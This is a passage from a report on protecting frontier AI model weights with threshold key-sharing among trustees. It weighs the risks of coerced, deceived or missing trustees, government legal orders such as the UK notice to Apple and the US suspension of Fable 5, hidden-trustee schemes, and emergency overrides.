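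**Rehearsed refusals** are unannounced false requests, sent with a dummy key so that a mistake releases nothing. They should train trustees to follow the procedure rather than to recognize fake audio, because Müller and Choong's listeners improved only from 67% to 71% with practice and stopped improving after about 20 clips. Rehearsals would also let the founders measure their own failure rate instead of relying on the 5% from 2009. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, they would need 59 refusals in a row. That would take about 20 months with nine trustees and four rehearsals each a year. The result would be an average, so one trustee could still be much more gullible than it suggests.

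Technical staff are a trustee's best protection against a false reason for recovering the weights. They can ask why the receiving machines need training software if the purpose is to restore a service, and they can run their own tests on a model inside an approved facility. Smaller governments may want to share a team to save money, but then they will all repeat its mistakes.

Most of these checks can run at the same time, so a planned deployment could fit them into a 14-day waiting period. After a disaster there may be only a day, which is enough for the software check, a call-back and a visit to the damaged building. The founders can compensate by limiting emergency requests to restoring an approved model, with the same safeguards, to an approved site. An attacker who fakes a disaster would then gain at most an extra copy at a site already approved to hold one.

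## Coerced trustees and missing trustees

A coerced trustee, unlike a deceived one, may know that a request is improper and still comply because a kidnapper is holding her son or a court has ordered her to. A government that wants to keep a foreign model offline might instead coerce trustees into withholding their shares from a proper request. A trustee who has lost her share has the same effect as one who withholds it.

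### Forced releases and blocked ones

With a threshold of t out of n, any t trustees can release the weights and any n − t + 1 can block a release. Raising the threshold therefore makes it harder to force a release but easier to block one. The table applies the binomial formula to nine independent trustees. For illustration, each trustee is given a 10% chance of yielding to pressure to release and, separately, a 10% chance of failing, for any reason, to supply a share for a proper request.

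| Threshold | Chance of a forced release | Trustees who can block | Chance of a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 9 | 0.83% | 6 | 0.0064% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.089% | 5 | 0.089% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.0064% | 4 | 0.83% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.0003% | 3 | 5.3% |
| 8 of 9 | 0.000008% | 2 | 23% |

With a threshold of five of nine, a block and a forced release are equally likely. At six of nine, a block is about 130 times as likely as a forced release. That seems a reasonable tradeoff, because a leak is permanent, while the developer can usually repeat a blocked request a month later. At eight of nine, more than one in five proper requests would fail.

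Allied trustees can also cause a block by refusing together. If the five allied founders did so 10% of the time, the risk of a block would be at least 10% under any threshold of five or more.

### Violence against people who hold keys

Cryptocurrency thefts give some idea of how often criminals use violence to get a key. Muncaster (2026), in *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses*, reports estimates from Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments. Kidnappers, home invaders and hostage-takers took about $30 million in the first half of 2026. Counting failed attempts, such as blocked ransoms, brings the total to $107 million. Home invasions made up 37% of incidents, up from 26% in 2023. In France, the worst-affected country, over 40% of attacks targeted a relative.

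A French case suggests how useful a list of key holders could be to attackers. According to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026*, a tax official in the Paris area allegedly stole and sold files on wealthy holders in 2024, including their addresses and holdings. In January 2026, the authorities made the case public, and a tax-reporting firm revealed that a separate breach had exposed about 50,000 customers. The average number of attacks per month rose from 1.9 in 2025 to 4.6 between January and June 2026. This timing is consistent with attackers using the leaked data, but doesn't prove that they did.

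A thief who wants one person's bitcoin may only have to threaten one household. To get a model's key under the six-of-nine rule, he would have to threaten officials of six governments before any of them raised the alarm. Most criminals couldn't do that, but an intelligence service might, and it would need to coerce only four officials to block a release. It could also use quieter threats, for example against relatives who live on its territory.

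### The British order to Apple

Governments can usually compel people through legal orders, without violence. In Britain, a minister can serve a communications company with a technical capability notice, requiring it to maintain the ability to help with investigations. Under *Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Section 253*, the minister must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner must approve it. The obligations can include removing encryption the company has applied. *Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Section 255* requires the company to comply and bars it and its staff from revealing the notice's existence without the minister's permission.

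Apple received such a notice over its encrypted iCloud backups. In February 2025 it withdrew Advanced Data Protection, the setting that puts the keys out of Apple's reach, from British users. The notice's contents are still secret, but Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that Apple appears to have complied by withdrawing the feature.

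Apple also went to court. The government wanted even the existence of the case kept secret, but the Investigatory Powers Tribunal refused in April 2025 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). In August 2025, the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The Financial Times then reported a new order, issued that September. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new demand as aimed only at British users.

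Apple brought a second claim in July 2026. On November 19, the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, and rejected the argument that saying so would damage national security. It has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, but expects to in the first half of 2027. Users outside Britain could still turn the feature on as of November 21, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

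No public evidence suggests that the notice unlocked accounts whose keys Apple lacked. Its visible effect was that British users lost a protection. A government could similarly leave a model trustee's current share alone but order the trustee to store its next share less securely after a refresh.

Secrecy may be the greater danger for a group of trustees. Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the American vice president and attorney general about the dispute, but had barred the company from discussing the details further with Congress. A trustee under a similar order couldn't warn the other eight. If the custody agreement required trustees to report every order, that trustee would have to break either the agreement or the law.

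The British power covers only postal and telecommunications operators, so it probably wouldn't cover an insurer that held a share, though it might cover a cloud company. Other laws could apply to either.

The government argues that elected ministers and independent judges, not technology companies, should make decisions about public safety. Some orders concerning a frontier model will be justified on the same grounds, such as an order to preserve evidence after a disaster. Trustees need a way to obey a legitimate order without giving one country control of the weights. The threshold helps because one trustee's compliance does not release any of the weights.

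### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a government order took a frontier model offline. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, three days after the model's release. The government cited national security and barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5* reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued the directive.

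The order did not require a complete shutdown, but Anthropic cut off everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. The government had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the flaw was minor and disagreed with the order, but complied. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

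A single letter to Anthropic was enough to stop the model. A quorum of trustees could not have kept it running, because they would have controlled the key to the stored weights, not Anthropic's legal permission to offer the service. The episode is much weaker evidence about forced releases, because the government restricted access and, by Anthropic's account, never asked for the weights.

A similar order could still block a release. If four of a model's nine trustees were American companies, a single letter from the US government forbidding them to send shares to a machine abroad would stop every foreign release, even if the other five trustees approved. The letter could take effect at once, before the trustees' 14-day objection period ended.

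### Trustees under a government, and governments as trustees

A company that holds a share can resist its government for a while by suing, as Apple did, and the government has to take a formal step that may eventually become public. When the government is the trustee, nobody has to coerce it, because a new minister can change the policy and the official who sends the share is following a lawful instruction.

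A government is better placed to resist outsiders because foreign courts generally can't order it to hand over a share, and it can protect its officials better than most companies can. But a stronger ally can still pressure it. During the dispute over Apple, a British official told the Financial Times that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down" because of American objections.

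The founders should therefore count shares by who can command them, regardless of who the agreement names as the holder. If the trustees are four governments and five companies, and the United States is one of the governments and home to three of the companies, it may be able to command four shares. Four shares are enough to block any release under a six-of-nine threshold.

No government should command more shares than the smaller of t − 1 and n − t, so that none can force or block a release. In a six-of-nine scheme, the limit is three. Forethought's nine founding governments, with one share each, stay within this limit if each keeps its share on its own premises and under its own staff.

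### Borders, delays and duress signals

Spreading shares across countries protects against some legal orders, but fewer than one might expect. The British law allows ministers to serve notices on people abroad and to require action there, although the courts can enforce only some of these notices against a recipient outside Britain. A multinational company is also exposed to orders from every government where it has staff, so a trustee with all its people and equipment in one country answers to fewer governments than one with offices in 40.

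Delays work best against criminals. Chainalysis notes that kidnappings are harder to carry out than home invasions, partly because a long stay with the victim exposes the attackers. A 14-day wait would force attackers to hold several officials, or their relatives, for the whole period. This works only if trustees can't reveal their shares early, so each share has to be kept in sealed hardware that enforces the wait.

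A two-week delay offers little protection against a government. Apple's dispute with Britain, for example, began in early 2025 and will continue into 2027. If coercers want to block a release, every day of delay helps them.

A **duress signal** is a code that appears to approve a request but secretly warns the other trustees. The device might also hand over a false share. But under Feldman's method, a kidnapper may be able to detect the false share using the same published numbers that trustees use. The kidnapper can also hold the trustee until the file opens. Sealed hardware that never displays the share is safer, because the trustee cannot reveal it.

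Duress signals may be illegal when the pressure comes from a court or minister. Section 255 would prohibit a recipient from telling the other trustees about a notice, either openly or in code. Some companies have published regular statements that they have received no secret orders, so that readers can infer they have received one if the statements stop. It is unclear whether stopping would count as disclosure under the British law.

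### Shares that no official can use alone

A trustee can divide its own share between two officials so that both are needed to use it. A kidnapper who takes only one of them can't obtain the share, but the trustee can't use the share if either official is missing.

Suppose each official has an independent 10% chance of yielding to pressure and an independent 10% chance of being unavailable. If each of nine trustees requires both of its two officials, a forced release becomes almost impossible, but the chance of a block under the six-of-nine rule rises from 0.83% with one official per trustee to 7.3%. If each trustee instead has three officials and requires any two, both risks are lower than with one official. The chance of a block is about 0.007%, and the chance of a forced release is about one in 27 million.

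This arrangement helps only against attackers who approach officials one at a time. A minister can instruct all three officials at once, and a court order served on a company binds all of its staff. The arrangement is well worth having against kidnappers and blackmailers, but it does not stop a government from using its own share.

### Hiding who the trustees are

An attacker who doesn't know who the trustees are can't choose which ones to threaten. But trustees are hard to hide in ordinary account recovery. Gong and Wang noted that an attacker who starts a recovery may see the reminder of who the trustees are, which is meant for a forgetful owner.

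In *Towards Self-Recovery and Metadata Privacy in Social Vault Recovery with Apollo*, Mishra, Colombo and colleagues (2025) propose a way around this. If Ruth used Apollo, her phone would send a small package to everyone in her address book. Her trustees' packages would contain real shares, and everyone else's would contain random numbers that look the same. Nobody but Ruth would know who the trustees were, not even the trustees themselves.

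After losing her phone, Ruth gets back in touch with people, proving who she is as she would in any recovery. Each time, her new phone collects another package and tries combining it with the others. A tag in each real package lets the phone detect a correct result. She doesn't have to remember her trustees, or even that she had a backup. With 150 contacts, 20 trustees and a threshold of ten, she would have to reach ten people if she remembered every trustee, about 30 if she remembered 40% of them, and about 71 if she remembered none.

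With ordinary secret sharing, testing the combinations would take too long, because 30 packages contain about 30 million groups of ten. Apollo therefore first cuts the key into several numbers that add up to it, then splits each number into shares with a low threshold, such as five. The same 30 packages contain only about 143,000 groups of five. In the prototype, the search after 30 contacts took 0.12 seconds, compared with more than 25 hours for a single layer. However, Ruth may need more trustees than the nominal threshold, since ten of them might hold too few shares of one of the numbers.

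Mishra and colleagues report that an attacker able to get shares from every second contact would recover the key less than 0.1% of the time. This can't hold for every design, because with 20 trustees and a plain threshold of ten, an attacker with the packages of a random half of the contacts would have enough real shares more often than not. Apollo's protection also depends on its two layers and on the chance that one of the many people an attacker approaches will warn Ruth. It does not protect against an attacker who extorts the key from Ruth herself.

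*How to Back Up High-Value Secret Keys* (Garg, Glaeser and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that hides the owner of the key instead. The system is for keys that people use perhaps once a year, such as those that control a cryptocurrency exchange's reserves. It uses BLS signatures, a type of digital signature that many parties can easily produce together. Restoring a key amounts to producing a signature that looks the same as anyone else's, so an observer can't use it to pick out people with valuable keys.

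Each custodian has an online part and an offline part, which is needed for recovery but not for creating a backup. With 100 custodians and a threshold of 67, a backup takes ten seconds of computing time and a recovery less than two milliseconds, though fetching offline equipment from 67 vaults would take much longer. With 100 independent custodians and the illustrative 10% risks, the chances of a forced release and of a block would each be below one in a billion. But it would be very hard to find 100 institutions that are both secure and independent of one another.

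**Hidden trustees are also less reliable.** Mishra and colleagues assume that contacts' devices keep their packages and respond when asked. That is plausible if the phone's operating system does this automatically, but an institution acting as a trustee needs budgets, vaults and trained staff. The founders couldn't rehearse refusals with trustees they didn't know, or check whether two of them used the same hardware. Anyone who kept a list of trustees to make this possible would become a target, as the French tax files did.

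An international project also cannot hide its members, because the treaty names them. It could keep secret which officials hold each country's share and where, which would make those officials harder to kidnap. But a government that wanted access to Canada's share could still put pressure on the Canadian government directly.

### An election that nobody could count

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) could not decrypt the results of its electronic election for three directors and four officers because one trustee, the cryptographer Moti Yung, had lost his part of the key. No attacker was involved. Three trustees each held a part, and decryption required all three. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* quotes the association as saying that it chose this arrangement to stop any two trustees from colluding to learn the outcome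 or read individual votes.

The association had to hold the election again. According to IACR (2025), the first vote ended on November 16 and the second ran from November 21 to December 20. Yung resigned as a trustee and Michel Abdalla, then the association's president, replaced him. Turner reports on the news site DIGIT that the association also adopted a threshold of two out of three and promised clearer written procedures for trustees.

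heise online's *WTF* describes the new threshold as slightly weakening the system's security. With the illustrative 10% risks, three out of three gives a 27% chance of a block and a 0.1% chance of collusion. Two out of three gives 2.8% for each. For an election that members can repeat, the old rule was not absurd, but it left no room for one ordinary mistake by an expert.

### A lost key to a model

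If enough trustees lose their shares, an encrypted backup becomes useless. The developer can't recover the model by rerunning a vote, and may have to train it again at a cost of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

As long as a copy is running, the developer can encrypt it under a new key and appoint new trustees. Losing trustees is therefore most dangerous for models that survive only as a backup, such as a retired version that researchers want to study. Daily renewal of authorization gives trustees a continuing veto, but it can also destroy the running copies. If four trustees disappeared, the running machines would stop and erase their weights, and the remaining five could not open the backup. The project should therefore not let an expired authorization erase the last working copy until the trustees have shown that they can still restore the key.

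Regular checks catch losses while enough shares remain to replace them. Suppose each of nine trustees has a 5% chance of losing its share each year. If nobody checks for five years, there is a 12% chance that four or more have lost theirs, leaving too few shares to recover the key. With yearly checks and replacements, the chance over five years is about 0.3%. Garg and colleagues built continual checks into their system because otherwise nobody would notice a missing key until the owner needed it.

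A temporary absence can also do harm. The developer may discover a dangerous flaw and urgently need an earlier version of the weights to fix it while four trustees are unreachable or under orders to refuse. Some repairs would not require trustees to release any weights. Anthropic, for example, addressed the flaw in Fable 5 with a new classifier, a separate program that screens requests. Developers should keep such safeguards outside the encrypted file where they can.

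### Emergency overrides

The simplest protection against missing trustees is a master key for emergencies, but it restores the single point of control that the trustees were meant to remove. If one official holds the master key and has a 10% chance of yielding to pressure, the chance of a forced release is at least 10%, whatever the threshold for everyone else. Dividing the override among five deputies and requiring three of them reduces the chance to about 0.9%, still more than 130 times the risk under the ordinary six-of-nine rule. An attacker will use whichever route is easier, and a government that wants the weights may declare an emergency to use the override.

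An emergency override is less dangerous if it can only stop a model or restore an approved version to an approved site. The receiving hardware has to enforce these limits, because a key that can decrypt the weights can decrypt them for any purpose. A government that already runs the model and controls the machines may still not respect the limits.

Adding trustees can serve the same purpose without a second route. With 12 independent trustees and a threshold of seven, the chance of a forced release is 0.005% and the chance of a block is 0.054%. Both are lower than with nine trustees and a threshold of six, and the weights can still be recovered with up to five trustees missing. But the founders would have to find three more institutions that can protect a share and that no existing trustee's government can command.
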